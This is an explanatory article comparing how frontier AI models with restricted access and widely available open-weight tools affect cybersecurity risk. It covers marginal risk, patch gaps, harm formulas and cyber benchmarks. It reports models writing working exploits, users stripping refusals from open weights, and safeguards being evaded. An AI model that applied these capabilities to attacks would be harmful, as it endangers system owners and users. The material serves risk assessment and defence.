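# How frontier AI models and widely available AI tools each affect cybersecurity

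## What is being compared

Cybersecurity is the work of preventing people from reading, altering or shutting down computer systems without permission. Attackers look for ways in, and defenders try to close them off and catch anyone who gets through. Both sides now use artificial intelligence, mostly large language models, which are programs that developers train on enormous amounts of text and code. These models can write software, explain it and look for mistakes in it. With the right tools attached, they can also run commands on a computer for hours without help.

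AI models differ in how good they are at security work and in who can use them. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given date, regardless of who can use it. In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, gave one such model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, and withheld it from the public. Anthropic explained in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious users. The same month, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency warned in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) that frontier models could reportedly cut the time needed to find a flaw and build an attack on it from months to hours. The agency had no sign of such misuse at that point.

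Meanwhile, millions of people, including attackers and defenders, were using chatbots, coding assistants, AI search tools and downloadable models. Most of these tools are weaker or older than frontier models, but almost anyone can use them cheaply.

### An attack from start to finish

An attacker who wants a company's customer records starts by finding out which of its machines can be reached from the internet, what software they run, and who works at the company. The consultancy Booz Allen calls this reconnaissance in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) and divides the rest of an attack into six more stages, beginning with initial access.

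Attackers can gain initial access through people or through software. A phishing message, which is a deceptive email or text, gets an employee to type a password into a fake page. An attack through software requires a vulnerability, which is a flaw that somebody could use to break the software's security, and an exploit, which is a working method of using that flaw to do something unauthorised. Finding the vulnerability and building the exploit are separate abilities, and as Epoch AI points out in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, such an attack takes both. Attackers can skip the finding if they use a vulnerability that someone has already made public and the company hasn't fixed. A vulnerability for which no fix exists yet is called a zero-day, and it is worth more to an attacker because even a careful company has no fix to install.

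Once inside, the attacker sets up a foothold that survives a restart or a dropped connection. They collect passwords and keys, turn an ordinary user's rights into an administrator's (privilege escalation), and move from machine to machine (lateral movement) until they reach their target. In Booz Allen's scheme, that is typically control of the domain, the central system that manages who can log in to what. From there, the attacker can copy the records, or lock them and demand a ransom.

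Real intrusions make poor experiments, so researchers build cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a person or a model can try an attack from start to finish. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs one called "The Last Ones", which it describes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing the attack shows that a model can carry out the steps, but not whether it would have been caught.

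A model by itself only takes in and produces text and similar data. To attack or defend anything, it needs a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, divides up the work and checks results. Booz Allen therefore argues that testing models in isolation materially understates the risk. A model that looks mediocre in one harness can look alarming in another.

### What defenders do

Much of the work of defending software has nothing to do with AI. The software's developers, or outside researchers who privately report what they find, have to find the flaws, ideally before attackers do. The developers then write a fix, usually called a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it.

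The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible to outsiders and its installation on users' machines. During that time, outsiders can use the fix to find the flaw. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) showed how GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

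Defenders' remaining job is to notice intruders and limit how far they get. CSA Singapore advised organisations to monitor network traffic and the use of powerful accounts, require a second proof of identity besides the password, divide networks into segments, and give each account only the rights its job needs. These measures work even when nobody knows which flaw the attacker will use. An attacker can do less with a stolen password if the login needs a second proof, or with a zero-day in one machine if that machine cannot reach the others.

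Much of this work is the same for attackers and defenders. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example of a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from a developer about to fix them or from someone who has copied another company's code. Defenders also write exploits, to prove that a flaw is serious or to check that a patch works. An AI developer that wants to block attackers and help defenders therefore cannot rely on the wording of requests alone.

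### Capability and access

A model can be both frontier and widely available, though people often talk as though the two were opposites. "Frontier" describes what a model can do, and "widely available" describes who can use it.

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, according to its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to the public with safeguards, meaning the refusals, monitoring, filters and account bans that a developer uses to limit misuse. Mythos is a restricted model, meaning that the developer offers it only to vetted users. Fable subscribers therefore have a frontier model for most work, but an older, less capable model usually answers the cybersecurity requests that Fable's filters flag. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also has a restricted model,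 which it announced in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered the model to a small number of approved customers because of concern about what attackers could do with it.

In all these cases the developer keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the billions or trillions of numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves. Customers send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can monitor the traffic, tighten the filters, ban a user or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. AISI stresses that the developer then permanently gives up most of those controls. Users can remove the model's trained refusals and run copies on private machines that nobody monitors. They also gain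 benefits that a hosted model cannot offer, such as keeping all their data on their own machines and knowing that no company can change the model they use.

The table compares four kinds of tool as they stood in late 2026. Anthropic publishes its terms in *Claude Mythos 5.2* and *Claude Fable 5.2*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI is the example for open weights and everyday products, and its prices appear in Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) and in *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is three or four characters of English according to Moonshot AI's *Model Pricing*. They charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens the user sends.

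| Kind of tool | Who can use it | What it costs | What its maker can monitor or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted model (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Organisations that Anthropic has vetted for security or life-science work | $8 per million tokens sent, $40 per million written | Anthropic stores use for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and can cut off one customer or all |
| Frontier model sold to the public with safeguards (Claude Fable 5.2) | Paying subscribers and developers | The same $8 and $40, or a subscription | The same, and filters pass many cybersecurity requests to a weaker model |
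| Open-weight model (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Anyone with the hardware to run it, or an account with a company that does | The cost of computing, or $2 and $10 on Moonshot's own service | Moonshot can police or close its own service, but has no hold on downloaded copies |
| Everyday coding and search products (Kimi's apps) | Anyone who signs up | Free, up to $199 a month | The maker runs the service, so it can monitor use, ban accounts and retire models |

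Mythos and Fable cost the same, so price isn't what keeps people away from Mythos. Vetting is. Nor are the sums large by the standards of either a security department or a criminal gang. AISI worked out from advertised prices that one long attempt at a cyber range, 100 million tokens' worth, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. (V4-Pro also got less far, and a cheap attempt that fails is no bargain.)

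A model that anyone can download may still be too large to run on an ordinary computer. The weights of Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot built K3.1 Pro, come to 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. An ordinary computer has far less memory than that, so most people who want such a model will rent servers or pay a company to host it. A host can monitor its customers if it chooses to, but a determined group with its own hardware can avoid that monitoring.

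Events in June 2026 showed what withdrawal means in practice. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then suspended access to both for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations only after the US government had lifted export controls and approved the step. The trade outlet SecureWorld reported in *Alert* that the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June, free of charge and under a licence that allows nearly any use. Ten days later, according to Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), Silicon Valley was praising GLM-5.2 while the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release its two models. By then, no government could have suspended GLM-5.2. Similarly, Moonshot plans to retire its older K2 models from its own service by the end of December 2026, but anyone who saved the published K2 weights can go on using them.

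The rows of the table overlap. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model for the company's chat site, coding assistant and developer service on the same day, and promised the weights by 4 November. "Everyday product" therefore describes how a model is packaged, and what a coding assistant or search tool can do depends on the model its maker uses. Some customers also get a frontier model's results without direct access to the model. Since August 2026, business customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning tool, have been able to run scans with Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws in their own code with suggested patches, but cannot ask Mythos for an exploit.

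### How the categories move

In June 2026, only a small group of partners vetted by Anthropic could use Claude Mythos 5. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, making the model available for anyone to download. On 8 December, AISI reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the two models did about equally well on three new cyber ranges, which it had built with stronger security measures than its earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest range. The lag, meaning the number of months between a frontier model's appearance and that of an open-weight model of equal measured ability, was five months in this case. That is slightly shorter than the six to seven months that Barry measured on a different scale in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

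By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.2, so Mythos 5 was no longer at the frontier. Open-weight models were therefore still behind, though they could do far more than in the spring. People who follow the race between AI companies care about the gap, but the improvement is more pressing for a hospital with an unpatched server. A better model elsewhere protects that server only if somebody uses it to find the flaw and the hospital then installs the patch.

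Whether two models are equal also depends on the task. SecureWorld reported that GLM-5.2 performed in roughly the same range as Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. AISI tested a wider set of skills and found GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. On simulated attacks, it found GLM-5.2 level only with Opus 4.5, from the previous November. These findings can all be right, because spotting a flaw in code is one early part of an attack, and a model that does it well may still fail partway through an attack on a network.

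### One use, and all uses together

One way to compare tools is by how much a single use can achieve. *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed vulnerability in the kernel, or core, of Windows. This result shows what the model can do when a skilled team uses it on a hard problem.

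The 31 minutes don't measure the combined effect of all the uses of a tool, which depends on how many people use it, what they use it for, whom they target and what they would have done without it. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, published in September, the security analyst Adrian Sanabria (2026) wrote that attackers were certainly using AI to improve phishing messages, clone websites and carry out parts of some attacks, but that he had seen little evidence of AI-made zero-days becoming the norm. He guessed that flaws several years old still kept opportunistic criminals "well fed", and that they would not do extra work unless forced to. If he is right, even a remarkable model that finds zero-days could make little difference to ordinary crime for a while, while a middling chatbot makes millions of fraudulent emails slightly more convincing. Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt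 AI quickly once it could do the entire job.

Both questions apply to strong models and common ones alike, though, because a single use can affect a very large number of people. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used a restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to study the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. They found two previously unknown vulnerabilities that an attacker could have combined, and reported them to Google, which issued a fix. That one investigation made Chrome safer for every user who installed the update. If an attacker had carried it out first, it would have put those users at risk.

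Answering either question requires a baseline. Uplift is how much better people do with an AI tool than with what they would otherwise have used. There is usually some alternative, and attackers already had search engines, published exploits and last year's models. Marginal risk applies the same idea to a release. It is the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools already available. Marginal risk can shrink while total risk grows. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro was public, a second open-weight model of the same ability would have added much less risk than the first, but the hospital with the unpatched server would have been no safer.

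## How to compare a strong tool few people have with a weaker tool many have

Marginal risk is a simple idea but hard to apply, because someone has to choose what to compare a model with. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that researchers disagreed about the dangers of open-weight models partly because each study covered a different part of the problem. They wanted every study to estimate marginal risk relative to either closed models or older technology such as web search.

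Kapoor and colleagues' procedure has six steps. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk that exists without open models, lists the defences already in place, presents the evidence that open models add to the risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions behind the analysis. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

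They also applied the procedure to the automated search for vulnerabilities. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program odd input until something breaks, and Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing break-ins. They knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search with an open model, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools and would pay to use them, and that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence.

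That conclusion was about the models of early 2024. Anyone repeating the assessment today would have much more evidence to consider, including Lee's Firefox exploits.

### The choice of baseline

The effect of releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that AISI found about level with Claude Mythos 5, depends on what it is compared with. If the baseline is a world without AI, the release added everything the model can do. If the baseline is the best open-weight model available the day before, it added only the improvement over that model. Compared with Mythos 5, it added almost no ability but let many more people use a model about that capable.

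A comparison between an open model and a hosted one also depends on how well the hosted model's safeguards work. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed models are safe. If attackers can get around a hosted model's refusals, they already have most of what an open model would give them, so releasing the open model adds less to what they can do.

The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer deciding whether to publish a model should compare it with what attackers would otherwise use over the next few months. A hospital setting its security budget needs to estimate the total risk instead.

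Judging releases one at a time can miss a large combined effect. Suppose twelve developers in turn each publish a model that raises unskilled attackers' success rate by 6% over what the previous one allowed. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but together the releases double the success rate (1.06^12 ≈ 2.01).

A fixed baseline catches this cumulative increase. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI has defined one of its danger thresholds by comparison with the tools available in 2021, according to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong. But a fixed baseline attributes the whole doubling to the twelfth model, which is also unfair, because holding that model back would prevent only the last 6%. It seems best to use the moving baseline for decisions about a single release and the fixed one to judge whether the whole run of releases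 has gone too far.

With open weights, the additions are also permanent. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that because developers of open-weight models cannot step in after release, they should set the capability levels that trigger extra precautions more conservatively than developers of hosted models. Some of them work at Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, so this argument does not come only from critics of open models.

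### How a capability spreads

Capabilities would spread even if nobody published any weights, because training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The cost fell because chips improved and algorithms needed fewer calculations for the same result.

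They write the relationship as *p* = *f*(*i*), where *i* is a developer's spending on computing power for training and *p* is the trained model's performance. The function *f* improves over time, so the same spending produces a better model.

- **The access effect:** a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it.
- **The performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance each year, so those who were already ahead reach something new.

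Pilz and colleagues describe three developers: one with a huge budget, one with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first, none of them can build a model with some dangerous capability. The developer with the huge budget becomes able to do so first, then the one with the moderate budget, and finally the individual. By then, the first developer has moved on to something better. On this account, a strong tool that few people have and a weaker tool that many have often offer the same kind of capability, but the strong tool's version is newer.

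In the basic model by Pilz and colleagues, each developer uses only the AI it trained itself. This describes cybercrime poorly, because attackers download or rent models. Pilz and colleagues also discuss how, when a rich developer publishes its weights, everybody else avoids the cost of training. Attackers' access therefore jumps when somebody publishes a good enough model, so the lag is a better guide to an unskilled attacker's prospects than the falling price of training.

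The leaders' advantage also shrinks wherever better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so there has been little room to improve since. Phishing may be close to a similar limit. Once an email convinces most of the people who read it, a more capable model can't improve it much, and the number of people who can send one matters more. But models still differ widely at finding zero-days in browsers, and whoever finds a flaw first can decide whether to fix it or use it.

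The same lead can protect people. Pilz and colleagues suggest that the developers of the most capable models use them to find vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them. Even if everyone's models were equally good, those who spend the most could run more copies. But defenders have to find the vulnerabilities and get the fixes installed before weaker models catch up.

### When more searching helps the defender

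Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, studied what happens when attackers and defenders get better at finding flaws at the same pace. They used contest success functions, which are formulas that turn each side's investment into its chance of winning, to build simple models of a ground invasion and of cyberattacks through undiscovered vulnerabilities. In both models, as both sides invest more, the attacker benefits while investments are small and the defender benefits once they are large. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

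An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy publication, explains how this works in software. At first, better searching mainly lets attackers find flaws that defenders have missed. In the long run, defenders find all the flaws, leaving attackers none to exploit.

A toy calculation, simpler than anything in Garfinkel and Dafoe's article, shows how the number of flaws attackers can use may rise and then fall as both sides get better at finding them. In it, a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find any given flaw with probability *q*, independently of one another, and defenders fix whatever they find. Attackers can use the flaws that they find and defenders miss, which number 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*) on average. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, attackers can use 9. They can use 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%.

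But an attacker may need only one effective vulnerability, while a defender has to deal with all of them, an old point that Kapoor and colleagues repeat. Even at 99% in the toy program, there is a 63% chance that at least one usable flaw is left.

A head start for defenders matters a lot in this calculation. If each side finds 50% of 100 flaws, attackers have 25 to use. If defenders find 80% while attackers still find 50%, attackers have 10. When attackers catch up to 80%, the number rises to 16, but if defenders have reached 95% by then, it falls to 4. Developers who restrict a frontier model to defenders are betting that defenders will stay ahead in this way.

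The model's weak point is its assumption that all the defenders' fixes arrive in time. If only half of them reach users before an attacker strikes, the number of usable flaws is 100 × *q* × (1 − *q*/2), which rises from 9.5 when each side finds 10% of the flaws to 50 when each side finds all of them. In this toy model, the number eventually falls as both sides find more flaws only if more than half of the fixes arrive in time.

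The calculation leaves out two features of real software that have opposite effects. Developers keep writing new code with new flaws, which helps attackers. But attackers and defenders who use similar models will probably find many of the same flaws, which leaves fewer for attackers than the calculation suggests. The lesson about patching still seems to hold. Better models on both sides could well favour defence where updates install automatically, as in most browsers, but not in old hospital equipment that nobody updates.

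### A formula for yearly harm

To compare a few dangerous attackers with many feeble ones, it helps to put both in the same unit. Dollars will do, although they leave out a good deal, such as a cancelled operation or a stolen diary. The formula has four factors, multiplied for each group of attackers and then added up:

yearly harm = the sum, over all groups, of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

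The numbers in the following example are invented. Twenty skilled groups each make 50 attempts a year, and a frontier model doubles their chance of success. Separately, 20,000 weak attackers use cheap tools to make three times as many attempts, with the same chance of success per attempt. In the last row, the stronger capability has spread to the weak attackers and doubles their chance of success too.

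| Attackers | Attempts each | Chance of success | Loss per success | Successes a year | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 skilled groups, before | 50 | 4% | $20m | 40 | $800m |
| The same, with a frontier model | 50 | 8% | $20m | 80 | $1.6bn |
| 20,000 weak attackers, before | 100 | 0.1% | $0.2m | 2,000 | $400m |
| The same, with cheap tools | 300 | 0.1% | $0.2m | 6,000 | $1.2bn |
| The same, after the stronger capability spreads | 300 | 0.2% | $0.2m | 12,000 | $2.4bn |

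The frontier model and the widely available tools each add $800m a year in losses, the former through 40 more large incidents and the latter through 4,000 more small ones. Counting incidents would make the widely available tools seem responsible for almost all of the harm, while looking only at large incidents would miss their contribution entirely.

Then the capability spreads, which doubles the weak attackers' success rate and raises harm by another $1.2bn, more than either of the earlier changes. The increase is this large because cheap tools had already tripled the number of attempts. If the weak attackers had still been making 100 attempts each, doubling their success rate would have added only $400m. This is the baseline problem again, since the marginal risk of a strong model is larger when weak models are already widespread.

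The formula should also include defence, which lowers the chance of success or the loss. Suppose defenders use frontier models to fix so many flaws that every attacker's chance of success falls by a quarter. The total for both groups drops from $4bn to $3bn, which more than offsets what the skilled groups gained. But if Sanabria is right that opportunistic criminals rely on flaws several years old, fixing new ones would do little to stop the weak attackers. The saving would then be a quarter of the skilled groups' $1.6bn, or $400m.

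The formula also wrongly treats its four factors as independent. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* objected that the number of attacks might rise sharply once an attack became very profitable, and that companies losing too much money would improve their defences. If the weak attackers' new success rate drew in 10,000 more people like them, the group's yearly harm would be $3.6bn instead of $2.4bn. If it prompted their victims to require a second proof of identity at login, the figure could fall below where it started. The post's writers agreed that this was a limitation, but doubted that experts could estimate the missing connections well enough to help.

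### Nine scenarios with estimated numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025) is the most detailed attempt to fill in such a formula with real estimates. It models nine kinds of attack. The least capable attackers are amateurs who send phishing emails and redirect a company's invoices. Somewhat more capable criminals steal data with bought passwords, or steal passwords to sell. Organised gangs flood websites with traffic or hold small and large companies to ransom, and state-level teams sabotage small and large power utilities. The ninth scenario is espionage by the best unit of a leading state.

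For each scenario, the team first estimated the harm without useful AI. They took numbers from police, government agencies, security companies and the press, and had an outside expert check them. They split the chance of success into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and assumed that an attack fails if any necessary step fails.

Their worked example is ransomware against small companies. Ten gangs make 200 attempts each, 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8m, for a total of roughly $102m a year. Recovery accounts for about $650,000 of each victim's loss. The average ransom is only $165,000 because they assume that 70% of victims pay nothing. As a check, they calculated that the gangs would earn about $210,000 per member before costs, which they found plausible.

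Murray and colleagues then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI changes each factor. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They tied the estimates to two benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models. For example, an expert might estimate how likely a gang was to get into a network if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of confidence. The experts then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

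This took so long that the nine experts covered only the ransomware scenario for small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The team then drew random values from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

The team distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Efficacy uplift is the chance of success with AI divided by the chance without it. Volume uplift is the same ratio for the total number of attacks (attackers times attempts). Target uplift means attackers move on to larger and better-defended victims. It can't be expressed as a simple ratio, so the team compared paired scenarios for small and large companies and for small and large utilities. In the invented example above, the frontier model gives the skilled groups an efficacy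 uplift of two, and the cheap tools give the weak attackers a volume uplift of three.

With the best models of 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for the amateurs' phishing, because AI could gather information about the recipients and personalise the emails. Efficacy also rose in seven scenarios, all except espionage and data theft with bought passwords. Volume rose most for phishing and data theft. There was little evidence of target uplift. More gangs attacked small companies, but hardly any more attacked large ones. More attackers tried to attack large utilities, but successful attacks on small utilities grew faster.

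AI didn't consistently help either the weakest or the strongest attackers more. No single factor drove the increase in every scenario, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would attract the police and need more infrastructure, so the invented example may be unrealistic in letting weak attackers triple their attempts without obstacles.

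Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, but this doesn't show that AI protects those victims. Although the simulated experts argued that the AI tools of 2025 would slow such attackers down, they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. When the original range had a long upper end, that change alone lowers the average.

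### What the estimates are good for

For ransomware against small companies with 2025's AI, the simulated experts' most likely total was $103m a year, but the middle 90% of results ran from about $9m to $1.75bn, almost 200 times as much. For an AI that could do every task in both benchmarks, the most likely total was $196m and the range was $30m to $2.9bn. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the second estimate is probably the better guide to the present, though its range is also wide.

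Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. Attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide their losses, so even the estimates without AI are based on little data. Neither benchmark tests the ability to trick people. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers get past any safeguards, and they did not account for new defences companies might adopt.

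They consider the results more useful for comparing risks and setting priorities. That is reasonable if every estimate is too low by the same proportion, because the order of the scenarios is still right.

The errors don't look equally large. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, their probabilities agreed to within 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. Human experts expected a much bigger increase in total harm, in some places more than ten times as big. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their estimates understate volume more than efficacy. That would make the weaker tool that many people use look less harmful relative to the strong tool that few people have.

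Better measurements of individual factors would help, and trials that compare people working with and without AI can provide some. Murray and colleagues note that such trials are expensive and can only test models that already exist. Nobody can run such a trial with a leading state's hackers and a real espionage target.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* preferred to describe a model to experts and have them estimate the total damage directly. The experts could then allow for profit-seeking attackers and alarmed defenders in their estimates. The authors replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that each expert may imagine a different situation when asked a broad one. They would like to try both methods and use one to check the other.

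A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine, so one success can have a huge number of victims, and the average loss per success is of little use to a planner. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* used roughly the direct method, asking survey respondents to estimate the damage from worms in 2026 with and without wide availability of an AI capability for such attacks. With wide availability, their median estimate of the chance of at least one attack costing $10 billion or more was roughly three times as high. Expected yearly damage was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and GovAI considers every figure highly uncertain. The respondents also disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

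## Benchmarks and simulated attacks

The experts who helped Murray and colleagues had to imagine an attacker whose model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. Testers have since run many more such tasks. They can give a strong model and a weak one the same problem on the same day, which nobody can do with real attacks. In the formula for yearly harm, the results bear only on the part of the chance of success that comes from technical skill.

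### Tests of a single skill

Many benchmarks are modelled on capture the flag, a game security professionals play against one another. The organisers hide a string of text, the flag, in a deliberately vulnerable program or server, and a player wins by breaking in and copying it. Marking is simple because the player either has the string or doesn't. Cybench, one of about fifteen cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI has catalogued, takes 40 of these tasks from four professional-level competitions.

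Benchmark puzzles are designed to have a solution, but real software isn't, so newer benchmarks use flaws that people found in real programs. CyberGym has 1,507 of them. The tester describes a vulnerability to the model, which then has to produce an input that crashes the program. To check that the model used the right flaw, the benchmark also requires that the same input not crash the repaired version.

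ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model can get from crashing a program to controlling it, which is much harder. It uses 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and leaves the standard protections switched on. A model can earn credit for up to 16 capabilities on the way to a complete exploit. The model gets full marks for arbitrary code execution, which means making the program run any instructions the attacker chooses.

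ExploitGym has 898 vulnerabilities in V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs. Models get no credit for partial progress, but the testers turn off the standard protections. The ExploitGym team told Epoch AI that 60 to 70% of the vulnerabilities can lead to arbitrary code execution, so a perfect model would score about 65%.

CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym all give the model a description of the flaw, so they measure how well it works from a known vulnerability and reveal little about how well it finds new ones. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code on which the best models still had room to improve. Microsoft's CTI-REALM is the only benchmark in Epoch AI's list that explicitly tests defence. It has models turn reports on attackers' methods into rules for detecting those methods in a company's logs.

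Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Most of the benchmarks in the list use the average success rate of a single attempt, but OpenAI counts one of its own simulated networks as solved if the model succeeds at least once in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten, independently each time, has an 81% chance of passing under that rule (1 − 0.9^16 ≈ 0.81). The rule is appropriate for an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, but the single-attempt score is the relevant one if the first failure sets off an alarm.

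### One scale for fifteen benchmarks

No model has taken all these tests, and 50% on one can be harder to get than 90% on another. Epoch AI's answer is an index built much as examiners build a common scale for pupils who sat different papers. In the general version of the index, each model has an ability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, and the expected score is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

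A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. If *a* is 1, a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its ability, 73% if its ability is one point higher than the difficulty, and 98% if it is four points higher. Two models that share no tests can still be compared, as long as other models link them through shared tests.

Epoch AI modified this method for its cyber index and lowered the maximum score on benchmarks with faulty or impossible tasks, to 95% for CyberGym and 65% for ExploitGym. On this index, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April 2026 reached its score about 7 months earlier than expected from the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

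Some commentators said that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that several early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview from before April, which was about equal to GPT-5.5. Other comparisons relied on benchmarks on which both models already scored near the maximum.

Barry used this index to measure the lag of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model.

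### How the gap depends on the skill

Combining scores into a single index obscures large differences between skills. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Claude Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can trigger crashes (84.5% versus 83.8%), but much lower on ExploitBench (54.4% versus 78.0%).

ExploitBench is probably a better guide here than CyberGym, because an attacker who wants to take over a machine needs more than a crash, and because CyberGym has little room left to separate good models from very good ones. Epoch AI suspects that the highest achievable score on CyberGym is below 95%, because the instructions don't make clear that the model has to use the flaw described. According to Anthropic, frontier models cause a crash more than 95% of the time if any crash counts.

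Even on ExploitBench, a model can earn points without completing an exploit. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* gives the model a score of 32%, ahead of 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20. All of Kimi K3's score was therefore credit for unfinished exploits. These could save time for an attacker skilled enough to complete them, but they are of no use to someone who can't.

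Earlier tests showed similar differences. In CAISI's evaluation, Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by 15 points on CVE-Bench, which involves attacking web applications with known flaws, and by 33 on Cybench. OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, scored 49.5% on Cybench, slightly above Anthropic's Opus 4 at 46.9%, but on CVE-Bench it scored 42.2% and Opus 4 scored 66.7%. A tester who used only one of these benchmarks could have reported either a small lead for the open-weight model or a large one for the closed model.

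The news site The Decoder suggests that exploit building may lag behind other skills because of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests, so a developer who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of ordinary programming and few exploits. If this is right, the filters slow rival models' progress on exploits as well as the people who send the requests. The results for Kimi K3 fit this explanation, but they could also mean that its developer spent less effort on exploits.

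### Saturated tests and developers' own scores

A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer show which is better. In the formula for the index, with *a* set to 1, a model's score rises only from 98% to 99% when its ability goes from four points above a benchmark's difficulty to five. A few badly written tasks can change a score by more than that. Mythos Preview had essentially saturated Cybench and CyberGym by spring, and most of its lead on the cyber index came from other tests, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

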